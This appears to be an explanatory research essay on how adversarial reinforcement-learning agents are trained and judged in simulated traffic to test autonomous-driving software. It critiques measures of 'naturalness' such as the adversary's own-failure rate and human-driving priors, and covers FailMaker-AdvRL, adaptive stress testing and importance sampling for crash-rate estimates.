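# Realistic or merely disruptive: how to define and test the naturalness of adversarially trained agents in simulated traffic

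## How driving software is tested against trained adversaries

Driving software decides when an automated car brakes, steers and changes lanes. Developers test it on roads, on closed tracks and in simulation, where a computer moves a virtual copy of the car through virtual traffic. In simulation, they can train some of the other road users, called adversaries, to make the car crash. Adversaries can expose weaknesses that ordinary traffic would reveal only once in millions of miles. They can also cause crashes by driving in ways that no person drives, such as ramming the car head-on, which shows developers nothing to fix in the software. Researchers therefore want adversaries to be "natural" or "realistic", but they disagree on what those words mean.

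### Why developers do not wait for crashes

Serious crashes are rare per mile driven. American roads saw 1.10 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (2026). Suppose a developer wanted to show by test driving alone that its cars do no worse. If deaths occur at random at a rate of r per mile, the chance of seeing none in n miles is about e^(−rn), which falls to 5% at n ≈ 3/r. For a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, this gives 275 million miles without a death, the figure that *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, a trade-press article, reports from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. RAND's *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) concluded that existing test fleets would need tens and sometimes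 hundreds of years to drive far enough.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has since covered about that distance. It reports over 270 million driverless miles through the end of June 2026, but it drove them in service, so they came too late to justify releasing the software. They also give engineers little evidence of where the software is weak, because they include so few serious crashes. On surface streets, Waymo reports 0.01 crashes with serious injury or worse per million miles, against 0.23 for human drivers in the same areas. Its rate works out at about three such crashes in 220.6 million miles.

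Simulated miles are cheap, but dangerous events are as rare in ordinary simulated traffic as they are on real roads. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) adds a second difficulty, which is that so many things can vary. Every road user has a position, a speed and a next move, and only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations are dangerous. A computer that samples them at random will spend nearly all its time on uneventful driving, which is the reason for using a search that targets failures.

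### The tested car and its opponents

*Failure-Scenario Maker for Rule-Based Agent using Multi-agent Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, 2019) describes a simple form of the set-up. One vehicle, the tested car, runs the software under test. Wachi calls it the player, and many other papers call it the ego vehicle. It shares the road with one or more adversaries, called non-player characters (NPCs), a term from video games. Other designs add background vehicles, which are neither under test nor adversarial.

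The simulation runs in episodes, each a short stretch of driving:

1. The simulator places the vehicles at starting positions, usually with some randomness.
2. At each time step the tested car observes its surroundings and acts by its own rules, while each adversary observes and chooses an action such as steering or braking.
3. The simulator works out where every vehicle ends up, and the next step begins.
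4. The episode ends when the tested car fails or the time runs out.

A failure is any outcome the test counts as bad. In most studies that means a collision, and in some it also includes leaving the road. Only the adversary changes from one episode to the next, while the tested software stays the same. Engineers call this black-box testing because whoever trains the adversary can give the software situations and watch what it does without seeing inside it.

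The adversary improves by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. Its policy, usually a neural network, is the rule that turns what it observes into an action. After each action it receives a numerical reward, and training adjusts the policy so that actions that led to high reward become more likely. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, give the standard objective as the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on to the end of the episode, where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, the discount factor, is between 0 and 1. When γ is below 1, a reward counts for more the sooner it comes.

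Simulated traffic can also come from simpler sources, whose weaknesses explain the interest in adversaries. A replayed recording moves a vehicle exactly as a real vehicle once moved, so the vehicle cannot react. If the tested car brakes earlier than the recorded car did, the replayed vehicle behind may drive straight through it. *Adversarial and Reactive Traffic Agents for Realistic Driving Simulation* (Ransiek, Reis and Sax, 2024) notes that replay therefore often makes real drivers look more aggressive than they are. Hand-written rules, such as "keep a safe distance from the car ahead", let vehicles react and so allow a closed loop, a simulation in which road users respond to one another. But vehicles that follow such rules tend to be too accommodating, and often stop to spare the tested car the consequences of its mistakes.

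Imitation learning trains a policy on recordings of human drivers, so that the simulated vehicle does what people did in similar situations. This may well be the obvious way to get natural behaviour in ordinary traffic. Rahmani and colleagues point out, however, that recordings usually lack the rare cases that matter most for safety testing, and that an imitating policy can behave oddly once a simulation drifts from its data. An adversary trained by reinforcement learning discovers dangerous driving without needing examples of it, but nothing in the method makes it drive like a person.

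### Why a reward for failure teaches ramming

The simplest reward gives the adversary 1 if the tested car fails and 0 otherwise. Early in training, the adversary steers almost at random and eventually hits the tested car, which earns it the reward. Training makes the actions before the collision more likely, so collisions happen sooner, until the adversary drives straight at the tested car. A subtler success, such as boxing the tested car in until it misjudges a lane change, requires a long sequence of correct moves and a real weakness in the software. The adversary would have to find both by chance before any reward could reinforce the strategy.

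Discounting widens the gap between a quick ram and a slow trap. In an example with ten steps a second, γ = 0.99 and invented success rates, a ram that takes two seconds and works nine times in ten is worth 0.9 × 0.99²⁰, or about 0.74. A trap that takes twenty seconds and works three times in ten is worth 0.3 × 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 0.04. An adversary that has found both will still choose the ram.

Wachi reports that adversaries trained only to make the player fail do so in whatever way they can, and that often all of them try to hit it at once. He calls the resulting failures "essentially useless" for real applications. *Towards Safer Self-Driving Through Great PAIN (Physically Adversarial Intelligent Networks)* (2020) describes an adversary whose reward lacked certain terms, including a penalty for straying from its path. It learned to block the road by circling in it at top speed.

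Penalizing the adversary for unlikely actions doesn't help much either. In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) simulated a crosswalk where the adversary controlled the pedestrians and the noise in the car's sensors. Their basic reward subtracted 10,000 points, plus a further penalty for distance, if an episode ended without a failure, and a smaller amount at each step for improbable actions. The search still found mostly collisions that were not the car's fault. In a version with two cars, it typically found cases where the lead car had stopped well short of the crosswalk and a pedestrian then walked up to that car.

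Some researchers see value in tests where an adversary rams the car. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning Framework for Benchmarking Collision Avoidance Mechanisms in Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) proposes adversaries that aim for collisions, to measure how well a car evades the worst that another driver could do. This is a coherent test, but it doesn't measure how the car copes with traffic.

Most researchers have instead changed the adversary's reward or constrained its behavior. Wachi penalizes the adversary when its own trip goes badly. *Generating Socially Acceptable Perturbations for Efficient Evaluation of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) rewards the adversary only for crashes that are the tested car's responsibility. Aréchiga and Deshmukh (2019), in *Automatic Testing With Reusable Adversarial Agents*, let the developer write constraints that encode "reasonable adversarial behavior", so the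 developer decides what is reasonable.

### Four questions inside the word "realistic"

Much of the disagreement comes from different uses of the word "unrealistic". Someone who calls a simulated manoeuvre unrealistic may mean that no car could move like that, that no person would drive like that, that it almost never happens, or that nobody can learn anything from the crash. The same manoeuvre can be unrealistic in one of these senses but not in another.

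Picture a motorway. The tested car travels at 30 metres per second (108 km/h). A slower car, at 25 metres per second, moves over from the next lane and settles 40 metres ahead. Test engineers call this a cut-in, and Ransiek and colleagues list it among the scenarios that the United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping defines. To see whether 40 metres is enough, one can use a safe-distance formula that Corso, Du and colleagues take from a set of driving rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety:

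d = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + ρa)² / 2b − v₂² / 2b

Here v₁ and v₂ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the time the rear car takes to respond, a is the most it might accelerate in that time, and b is how hard both cars can brake. With the limits from the experiment (0.1 g for a and 0.7 g for b) and a response time of half a second, d is about 37 metres. So the tested car can avoid a collision even if the other driver brakes as hard as those limits allow. If it crashes anyway, the software has a fault. This cut-in meets all four criteria, and small changes make it fail them one at a time.

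*Is the motion physically possible?* A simulated car might match an ordinary merge in gap, speeds and timing, but slide across the 3.5 metres between lanes in half a second. Starting and ending with no sideways speed, it would need a sideways acceleration of at least 56 metres per second squared. That is nearly six times gravity, while ordinary tyres on a dry road manage about one times gravity, so a check on acceleration catches the impossible path. The driver's decision and the resulting situation are still ordinary, and the tested car still has room to brake, so its failure to do so would be worth knowing about.

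An adversary might copy each of the tested car's steering movements within a twentieth of a second for a full minute, then pull ahead and cut in at the usual distance. Any car could make these movements, but no person reacts that fast. The cut-in's gap and speed are both common, so comparing only those numbers with recorded traffic would not reveal the inhuman reaction time.

A situation can be rare even when the drivers in it behave as most people would. Suppose a ladder falls off a lorry in the next lane, and the driver behind the lorry swerves out 40 metres ahead of the tested car, as most people would. The tested car has room to brake, so a crash would point to a fault that its developers could fix. But a car might drive for many years without encountering this situation.

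*Does the failure teach anything?* Finally, the other driver misses the tested car in the mirror and merges three metres ahead of its bumper, with traffic on both sides. People make this mistake often enough. At a closing speed of 5 metres per second, half a second of response time uses up 2.5 metres and braking needs another 1.8, so the cars collide whatever the software does. But the tested car arguably should have hung back before it drew level, so whether the failure teaches anything depends on how early in the encounter the assessment begins.

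The separation between these cases is a little artificial, because a motion that no car can make is also one that no person makes, and its frequency is zero. The cases can still be distinguished by looking separately at how the car moved, how its driver behaved, what situation the tested car then faced and whether it could have avoided a crash. A definition of naturalness that measures only one of these may not capture the rest.

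### Finding faults and estimating a crash rate

How much each question matters depends on what the developer wants from the adversary. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) formally defines three possible aims. Here x is everything the adversary does in an episode, and p(x) is how likely that is in the real environment. The first aim, called falsification, is to find any x that makes the system fail. The second is to find the failure with the highest p(x). The third is to estimate the crash rate, meaning the probability of failure when each x occurs as often as it would in the real environment.

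A test meant to find faults must produce failures that are possible and that developers can learn from. The falling ladder is a useful find by this standard, unlike the driver who merges three metres ahead. How often a failure occurs matters here mainly for deciding what to repair first. In *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning for Improving the Robustness of Multi-agent Autonomous Driving*, Sharif (2021) trained an adversary to find failures and then retrained the tested cars on them, after which the cars collided less and left the road less often. The failures found also need to be varied, since falsification tends to return the same one repeatedly (*Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, 2024).

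*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) starts from a probability distribution over ordinary traffic and estimates how often a safety measure falls below a threshold. The estimate depends on the accuracy of that distribution. If an adversary makes the tested car crash in 300 of 1,000 episodes, that does not mean the car crashes on 30% of its trips. To estimate the rate on the road, testers have to correct for how much likelier the adversary made each crash, a technique called importance sampling, so that rare events count only in proportion to their true probability.

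The crash rate should also include the three-metre merge. That collision reveals no fault to repair, but the people in the car are hurt just the same. Waymo's published rates count crashes regardless of who was at fault. A developer who excludes every unavoidable collision will have a better list of faults to repair but will report a crash rate that is too low.

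## Counting the adversary's own failures

One way to define naturalness is by the adversary's own-failure rate, the share of episodes in which the adversary itself collides or otherwise fails. Ordinary drivers try not to crash, so an adversary that keeps crashing is not driving like one. This definition requires no recordings of human drivers. Wachi used the measure to evaluate FailMaker-AdvRL, his method for training adversaries to make the tested car fail while avoiding failures of their own.

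### How FailMaker-AdvRL trains an adversary

In slides about the paper, Wachi compares the method to an exercise in astronaut training. One astronaut follows the instructions on a green card, such as pretending to be sick, in order to make a colleague fail. The exercise is a fair test because astronauts do fall ill. To get something similar on the road, he gives each adversary a reward with two parts:

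r = r̂ + α·r̄

Here r̂ is the personal reward, which the adversary earns by pursuing its own aims, such as reaching a destination quickly. The adversarial reward, r̄, is for making the tested car fail, and α sets its weight relative to the personal reward. Wachi assumes that an adversary loses personal reward when it behaves unnaturally. His slides list what this reward should discourage, including unrealistic traffic violations and damage from hitting other cars or objects.

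How well this works depends on α. Suppose ramming makes the tested car fail with probability p₁ and reduces the adversary's personal reward by L, while some cleaner tactic makes the car fail with probability p₂ and doesn't reduce that reward. Ignoring discounting, ramming gives the adversary a higher expected reward whenever α(p₁ − p₂) is greater than L. Early in training the adversary has no cleaner tactic, so p₂ is close to zero, and only a loss about as large as α will keep it from ramming. But a loss that large may make the adversary stop attacking altogether and drive to its destination. The paper doesn't state which α Wachi used.

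The rest of FailMaker-AdvRL helps the adversary find a cleaner tactic by identifying which adversaries caused a failure, which is often unclear when several share the road. The method re-runs each failed episode with the tested car and one adversary at a time. An adversary that makes the car fail on its own is a class 1 contributor. The method then tests the remaining adversaries in pairs to find class 2 contributors, and continues with larger groups up to a size limit, K, that the developer sets. With ten adversaries and K = 2, this can take 10 + 45 = 55 extra runs per failure. Wachi argues that a small K is enough in practice because traffic accidents usually come from interactions among a few cars.

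Next, the method spreads the adversarial reward over the episode's time steps, because a single reward at the end would give the adversary little indication of which actions had mattered. Each step's share is proportional to e^(−βd), where d is the distance between the adversary and the tested car, and the biggest contributor's shares add up to 1. In the simpler of Wachi's two experiments, β is 2, so a step at distance 0.1 receives about six times as much as a step at distance 1. Other contributors receive amounts that depend on how close they came, with a 10% reduction for each class after the first. The formula rewards an adversary's actions near the tested car whether or not they caused the failure.

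The last component addresses a shortage of examples in which the tested car fails. The adversary learns from a store of past experience called a replay buffer. If the tested car rarely fails, nearly all of that experience comes from unsuccessful attacks. FailMaker-AdvRL therefore keeps one buffer for the tested car's successes and another for its failures, and draws a set share of every training batch from each. In the simpler experiment, half of each batch came from failures for the first 2,500 episodes and three quarters after that.

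### The driving experiment

Wachi first tested the method in an abstract world where simple agents move around a two-dimensional plane, then in Microsoft's AirSim simulator, where vehicles drove on a two-lane, one-way coastal road. The tested car only followed a path that a person had demonstrated and moved away from the nearest adversary when one came closer than a set distance. The adversaries had the same path, and their personal reward depended on how closely they kept to it and how fast they drove. Every vehicle could observe the true state of the simulation, so the tests did not include blind spots or sensor noise.

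Wachi tested each adversary over 1,000 episodes and counted failures, meaning accidents or very late arrivals. The tested car's failures measured how adversarial the situations were, and the adversary's own failures measured the situations' "naturalness (i.e. usefulness)".

| How Wachi trained the adversary | Tested car failed | Adversary failed |
|---|---|---|
| Good agent (personal reward only) | 3.4% | 2.9% |
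| Pure attacker (adversarial reward only) | 98.0% | 98.0% |
| Both rewards, no further help | 5.4% | 1.9% |
| Both rewards, split replay buffer | 8.1% | 2.6% |
| Both rewards, allocation by distance | 42.3% | 1.8% |
| Both rewards, allocation by distance, contributor identification | 65.6% | 2.0% |
| Full FailMaker-AdvRL | 78.1% | 2.8% |

With two adversaries, FailMaker-AdvRL made the tested car fail in 84.5% of episodes, while the adversaries failed in 3.2% and 3.4%.

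With only the personal reward, the adversary does little more harm than the good agent. Spreading the adversarial reward by distance has the largest effect on the attack. Adding contributor identification raises the tested car's failure rate from 42.3% to 65.6% with one adversary on the road, and from 60.8% to 79.6% with one adversary in the abstract world. These gains are harder to explain, because re-running an episode with its only adversary just repeats the episode, so this step should change nothing. Wachi reports one figure per method, without repeated training runs or error bars, so some of these gaps may be due to chance.

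Chance also affects the own-failure rates. A rate of around 2.8% measured over 1,000 episodes has a standard error of about half a percentage point. The good agent and all the adversaries with a personal reward have rates between 1.8% and 2.9%, which is too narrow a range to rank them. The measure can therefore only separate the pure attacker from the other agents.

The pure attacker and the tested car failed at matching rates, which indicates that a collision between the two cars counts as a failure for both. FailMaker-AdvRL's adversary failed in 28 of 1,000 episodes, and the tested car failed in 781. So in at least 753 of those failures, the tested car hit something other than the adversary or arrived very late. The paper doesn't separate the accidents from the late arrivals.

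In the accident Wachi showcases, the adversary passes the tested car in the left lane and the tested car hits a rock, while the adversary touches neither the car nor any obstacle. This find looks useful because, as Wachi describes it, the tested car has a rule for keeping away from other vehicles but none for checking what lies on the other side, and an engineer could add one. Overtaking on the left is also ordinary on a two-lane road where traffic keeps right. But whether this pass was ordinary depends on how close the adversary came, and the own-failure rate would be the same at two metres as at twenty centimetres. One episode also can't show how many of the other failures were of this kind.

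### From few failures to natural driving

Wachi's reasoning has several steps, which he doesn't set out separately:

1. Drivers have aims of their own, such as arriving soon and undamaged.
2. An adversary that drives unnaturally sacrifices those aims, and so loses personal reward.
3. The adversary's own failures show whether it has lost much personal reward.
4. An adversary that rarely fails is therefore driving naturally.
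5. The failures that a natural adversary causes are the ones that help developers.

It is hard to quarrel with the claim that drivers have aims. The claim that unnatural driving sacrifices them is much less secure.

An adversary could pull alongside the tested car and drift sideways until they are half a metre apart. When the tested car moves away, the adversary could follow until the tested car runs off the edge of the road, then straighten up and continue to its destination. It would have kept its speed, stayed near its path and touched nothing, so the episode would not count as one of its own failures. If it did this in 900 of 1,000 episodes and clipped the tested car in another 10, its own-failure rate would be 1%, lower than the good agent's 2.9%, even though witnesses to such driving on a real road would call the police.

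Wachi's set-up may encourage this tactic. The tested car retreats from any vehicle that comes too close, and the adversary gets the most credit for what it does at close range. An adversary that learned to herd the tested car off the road could collect the full adversarial reward and keep nearly all of its personal reward. The episode with the rock may be a mild example of this.

Blocking raises a similar problem. *Adversarial Evaluation of Autonomous Vehicles in Lane-Change Scenarios* (2020) trained adversaries against two lane-changing models. In most runs one model crashed, but the other got stuck because of the adversarial vehicles. A car can block a lane change without any risk to itself by holding its place in the next lane, as people do in heavy traffic when they don't want to let someone in. It is less natural for three cars to coordinate to box in a fourth, but they can also have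 an own-failure rate of zero.

An adversary can also avoid crashing by driving better than any person could. The adversaries in AirSim always knew the true position of every vehicle. An adversary that reacts within a twentieth of a second will have fewer accidents than a human driver, so its inhuman reactions improve its score.

### Drivers who crash

Conversely, Wachi treats a situation as unnatural when the adversary itself loses a large personal reward. But people lose things they care about on the road every day, usually because they made a mistake.

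A drowsy driver on a two-way road may drift across the centre line towards the tested car. If the tested car doesn't react, the two collide. If it swerves out of the way, the drowsy driver may carry on into a ditch. Either way the drowsy driver has failed, so the episode counts as unnatural, even though it is easy to believe. Developers would want to know whether their car brakes or moves aside in time, but they are unlikely to find out from an adversary with a strong personal reward, because training steers it away from this behaviour.

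Footage of real crashes contains many such lapses. In *RCG*, Stoler, Yang and colleagues (2025) labelled the behaviour of 385 road users in about 144 crash scenarios from surveillance video. They judged 117 manoeuvres to be unsafe, and in 83 of these the road user did not react. In one example, a car brakes to soften a collision while a cyclist fails to respond. The researchers left out unavoidable collisions and picked videos that showed subtle or reactive behaviour, so the proportions don't indicate how common such lapses are, but the footage does confirm that people sometimes fail to react.

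For a related reason, Stoler and colleagues choose not to penalize adversaries for leaving the road. They point out that drivers in real crashes often leave it, so this needn't be implausible in a dangerous situation. Others still treat leaving the road as a sign of poor realism. *CCFM* (2026), which presents a method for generating dangerous scenarios, counts how often the adversary leaves the drivable area in scenarios where it and the tested car collide, and lists the result under "Behavioral Realism". *Collision Snapshot Guided Time-Reversed Safety-Critical Scenario Generation* (2026) also cites a high off-road rate as evidence about realism.

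Stoler and colleagues have the stronger argument, at least where a collision has already occurred. If drivers leave the road in, say, 20% of real collisions, they should also do so in about 20% of simulated ones. A method with an off-road rate of zero would then be less realistic than one with a rate of 20%. A high off-road rate is still suspicious when the adversary leaves the road before anything has gone wrong.

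A more basic difficulty is that the count ignores who is at fault. If the adversary makes an ordinary motorway cut-in and the tested car has room to brake but runs into the back of it, both cars have collided, so the episode adds to the adversary's own-failure rate. Yet the adversary did nothing strange, and the crash exposes a serious defect in the tested software. An adversary that repeatedly exposed this defect would look the same on this measure as one that rams the tested car.

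### What counts as the adversary's own failure

Some researchers avoid this problem by changing which collisions count against the adversary. *Adversarial Safety-Critical Scenario Generation using Naturalistic Human Driving Priors* (2024) gives the adversary +1 for hitting the tested car and −1 for hitting any other vehicle. *Towards Safer Self-Driving Through Great PAIN (Physically Adversarial Intelligent Networks)* also rewards the adversary for colliding with the tested car and penalises it for colliding with anything else. Such a penalty keeps the adversary from hitting other vehicles on its way to the tested car. *Adv-BMT* (2025) uses the rate of collisions between adversaries and background vehicles as an indicator of realism. But none of this discourages ramming the tested car, which is what Wachi wanted to prevent. The 2024 method has a separate reward for naturalness.

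Srinivasan, Paras and Bera (2025), in *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, try a compromise. Their adversary gets 1 if only the tested car collides, 0.5 if both do, −1 if only the adversary does, and 0 otherwise. This makes ramming less attractive, but a clean tactic, in which only the tested car collides, is the better choice only if it succeeds more than half as often as ramming. For example, ramming that works in 90% of episodes averages 0.45 per episode, while a clean tactic that works in 40% averages 0.40, assuming the remaining episodes end without a collision. Srinivasan and colleagues judged the adversary by how far it reduced the tested car's reward and did not check separately whether it drove naturally.

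Even in Wachi's stricter version, an adversary's own failures are a rough guide to how much personal reward it gave up. His AirSim adversaries earned personal reward continuously for speed and for staying close to the path. An adversary could lose a third of that reward by weaving and braking for no reason, and still arrive undamaged and not very late. Since Wachi defines unnatural situations by the loss of personal reward, he could have compared each adversary's average personal reward with the good agent's, but the published results contain only failure rates.

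### Scoring an adversary on what it trained for

Comparing personal rewards would bring the measure closer to Wachi's definition, but it would also make it more obvious that the evaluation largely repeats the training objective. In the abstract world, an adversary's personal reward falls when it collides or arrives late, and Wachi then evaluates the adversary by counting how often it fails. The overlap is less exact in AirSim, where the description of the personal reward mentions only path and speed. But a collision will usually stop a car or knock it off its path, and a slow car arrives late, so the same events still lower the adversary's reward.

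A low own-failure rate is therefore good evidence that the training worked. The training could easily have failed, since with a larger α the adversary might have kept ramming. But a low rate can't show that Wachi's personal reward described natural driving well, because the rate measures only the behavior that the reward trained.

The comparison with the pure attacker has the same limitation. Its training gave it no reason to avoid a crash, so it was bound to do badly. A more informative check would measure something that no adversary was trained for. Researchers could compare the adversaries' accelerations with those of human drivers, or show people videos of the 781 failures and ask how many looked like real traffic. If adversaries with a low own-failure rate also did well on those checks, that would be evidence that the rate measures naturalness.

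### Natural and useful

By writing "naturalness (i.e. usefulness)", Wachi also assumes that natural failures and useful failures are the same. Ramming fits this assumption because it is neither natural nor useful.

However, a natural failure is not necessarily a useful one. The merge three metres ahead of the bumper is a natural mistake, but it gives the software no way to avoid a crash, while the impossibly fast slide between lanes can still expose a real fault. Whether a failure is useful depends largely on whether the tested car could have avoided it, which the adversary's own record does not show.

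Some later work measures these properties separately. *Proposal-Conditioned Latent Diffusion for Closed-Loop Traffic Scenario Generation* (2026) uses collision rates to assess whether interactions are feasible, and compares acceleration and jerk (how quickly acceleration changes) with real driving to assess whether the motion is natural. This is closer to current usage. Researchers typically take realism to mean similarity between the distributions of real and simulated scenarios, according to *Adversarial and Reactive Traffic Entities for Behavior-Realistic Driving Simulation* (Ransiek, Reis and colleagues, 2024).

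### Why developers might use it anyway

The main advantage of the own-failure rate is that it takes almost no extra work to measure, because the simulator already has to detect collisions. A developer can count the adversary's collisions in every episode without hiring people to watch videos.

It also requires no data on human driving, which a developer may not have for a new city or an unusual junction. A reward for arriving quickly and undamaged makes sense in either place.

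Counting an adversary's own failures does catch ramming. A developer who rejected any adversary with an own-failure rate above 10% would have excluded only Wachi's pure attacker. The idea is also useful during training. The circling adversary in *Towards Safer Self-Driving Through Great PAIN* had no reward for reaching a destination, which supports Wachi's point that adversaries behave less absurdly when they have one.

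A developer can get most of these benefits by treating a very high rate as a reason to review the episodes, which may show ramming or a tested car that keeps rear-ending ordinary traffic. A low rate doesn't make that review unnecessary.

### Is a low rate necessary or sufficient?

An adversary can have a low own-failure rate and still drive unnaturally, as the one that squeezes cars off the road does. Its rate can be lower than that of an adversary that isn't attacking at all, so a threshold strict enough to exclude it would also exclude the non-attacking one.

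An adversary can fail in a single episode and still behave naturally. The drowsy driver fails, as does the driver whom the tested car hits from behind, and both behave like people. Over a large and representative sample of driving, however, a low failure rate is close to necessary for naturalness. Human drivers crash on a tiny fraction of their trips, so simulated drivers who crash on 98% of theirs do not represent the population. Even Wachi's good agent is a poor driver by that standard, since it fails about once in every 34 trips.

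Adversarial testing seeks out the rare occasions when something goes wrong, so it doesn't produce a representative sample of driving. On those occasions, the other driver has often made a mistake or become part of the crash. A realistic adversary should therefore fail as often as people do in the same dangerous situations, rather than never or at the rate for ordinary trips. Working out how often people fail in those situations takes data on human driving, which counting the adversary's own failures was supposed to make unnecessary.

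## Naturalness as probability under human driving

Recordings of human driving allow a more direct definition, in which an adversary's behaviour is natural to the degree that people are likely to drive that way. Researchers measure this with a human-driving prior, a model fitted to recorded driving that assigns a probability to each action a road user could take. Under this definition, ramming is unnatural because people almost never do it, regardless of the consequences for the adversary. If a drowsy driver drifts across the centre line, the naturalness of that behaviour depends on how likely such drifting is in real traffic, even if it ends in a crash.

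The prior assigns a probability p(u | s) to an action u in a situation s, which typically consists of the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles. To score a whole manoeuvre, researchers multiply the probabilities of its steps or, equivalently, add their logarithms. A step with a probability of 0.1 adds −2.3 to the total, and one with a probability of one in a million adds −13.8.

### Searching for the most probable failure

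Adaptive stress testing, which researchers first applied to aircraft collision avoidance in 2015, builds these probabilities into the search for failures. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, point out that a search can almost always reach some failure. An oncoming car can swerve into the tested car's lane at the last moment, for example, and no software could avoid the collision. They therefore look for the failure that is most likely to happen:

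maximise p(x₀ | s₀) × p(x₁ | s₁) × … × p(x_T−1 | s_T−1), provided that the episode ends in a failure at step T

Here xₜ is everything the adversary controls at step t, which can include other road users and the noise in the car's sensors. To turn this into a reward, Lee and colleagues give the adversary ln p(xₜ | sₜ) at each step, so that less likely actions are penalized more. At the end, the adversary receives a bonus if it caused a failure, or otherwise a penalty that depends on how close it came to causing one. If the bonus and the penalty are far enough apart, the adversary first learns to cause a failure and then learns to make that failure more probable. Rewards are not discounted, because every step has to count equally in the product.

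Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, applied the method to a car approaching a crosswalk. They hand-set the prior for pedestrians to a bell curve centred on zero acceleration, so the average pedestrian keeps walking straight at the same speed. In one of their three starting arrangements, walking this way took a pedestrian into the car's path, and the best failure scored −1.7, close to the maximum of zero. This failure was also useful. The car had ignored pedestrians until they stepped into the road, so Koren and colleagues could suggest that the car look beyond the kerb. In the best failures from the other two arrangements, which scored −62 and −52, a pedestrian turned towards the car. Koren and colleagues concluded that these collisions were no help in improving the software.

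In this small experiment, the most probable failure was also the useful one. But its score depends heavily on a prior in which pedestrians ignore cars. Koren and colleagues acknowledge that real behaviour could depend on where the vehicle is and how attentive the pedestrian is. If the prior included people who look before they cross, the same walk would be less probable.

The score also isn't quite a log-probability. At each step Koren and colleagues use −ln(1 + M), where M is the distance from the average action in standard deviations. Under a bell curve, the log-probability falls by M²/2. One movement ten standard deviations from the average lowers their score by 2.4, while ten movements of one standard deviation each lower it by 6.9 in total. Under a bell curve, the reductions are 50 and 5. Their formula therefore rates the single extreme movement as more natural than the ten slight ones,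 which reverses the bell curve's ranking.

Even with exact probabilities, the search doesn't require the tested car to be at fault. That is why Corso and colleagues, who used the same method at their crosswalk, found mostly collisions that were not the car's fault. Koren and colleagues propose counting only collisions for which the tested car is responsible, which adds a criterion other than probability.

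### From one failure to a crash rate

The most probable failure also says little about how often the car fails. A thousand other failures, each half as probable, would together be 500 times as likely. To estimate the total, testers have to sample many episodes. Lipkis and Agogino (2023), in *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, use what the adversary has learned to make failures common in the sample, and then correct for it by importance sampling:

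P(failure) ≈ (1/n) × the sum over n episodes of f(x) × p(x) / q(x)

In this formula, f(x) is 1 if the episode ends in a failure and 0 otherwise, p(x) is the episode's probability in real traffic, and q(x) is its probability in the simulator. The ratio p(x)/q(x) is the episode's weight.

Suppose a human driver makes a certain dangerous cut-in once in a million encounters. If the simulator produces it with a probability of 0.1, each simulated cut-in gets a weight of 0.000001 / 0.1, or 0.00001. About 1,000 such cut-ins will occur in 10,000 simulated encounters. If 30% of them end in a crash, the 300 crashes have a combined weight of 0.003. Dividing by 10,000 encounters gives an estimate of 3 crashes in 10 million encounters, assuming that nothing else causes a crash. With cut-ins at their natural frequency, the tester would need more than three million encounters, on average, to see a single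 crash.

Lipkis and Agogino tried the method on a simple runway problem for which they could calculate the true failure probability, about 4.0 in 10 trillion. After training an adversary, they used ten million samples to estimate it at 3.3 in 10 trillion, with a standard error of 1.4. Direct sampling would have needed about 2.5 trillion runs to produce one failure.

### Natural traffic with a few adversarial moves

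Importance sampling becomes unreliable when a simulator changes many things at once, because each episode's weight is the product of one factor per change. A few episodes can get enormous weights and dominate the estimate. Earlier work on lane changes avoided this by varying only the starting conditions. It ran 2,000 to 20,000 times faster than natural simulation, according to *Adversarial Evaluation of Autonomous Vehicles in Lane-Change Scenarios*, but didn't model how the vehicles interacted over time.

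In *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021) keep the interaction between vehicles and change very few of their moves. They started with highway driving recorded by equipped cars in two University of Michigan programmes. Each simulated vehicle chooses one of 33 actions every second: a lane change to either side or one of 31 accelerations. It normally picks each action as often as the recorded drivers did in the same situation.

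At each step the simulator also calculates how critical every possible move is:

criticality = probability that a human driver makes the move × probability that a crash follows

Because the tested software is a black box, Feng and colleagues use standard driver models in its place to estimate the chance of a crash. If any vehicle has a move with positive criticality, the vehicle with the highest total criticality becomes the adversary for that second. With probability ε, the simulator draws the adversary's move from the natural distribution. Otherwise, it chooses among the adversary's moves in proportion to their criticality. All the other vehicles drive naturally. Sampling from the natural distribution with probability ε ensures that no single adversarial choice has a weight above 1/ε.

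The adversary rarely chooses ramming under this rule. If a ram always causes a crash but people do it once in a billion encounters, its criticality is one in a billion. The cut-in from the earlier example has a criticality of 0.000001 × 0.3, which is 300 times as high, so the adversary chooses it 300 times as often.

*Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) gives the same product, scaled to sum to 1, as the optimal sampling rule when the crash probabilities are exact. An adversary that follows this rule behaves as human drivers would in the crashes that the tested car would really have. It runs off the road or hits other cars as often as people do in those crashes, which Wachi's measure could not ensure. But the adversary's behavior then depends on how good the tested car is. If the software survives every survivable cut-in, most of the remaining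 crashes will be unavoidable and reveal no fault to repair.

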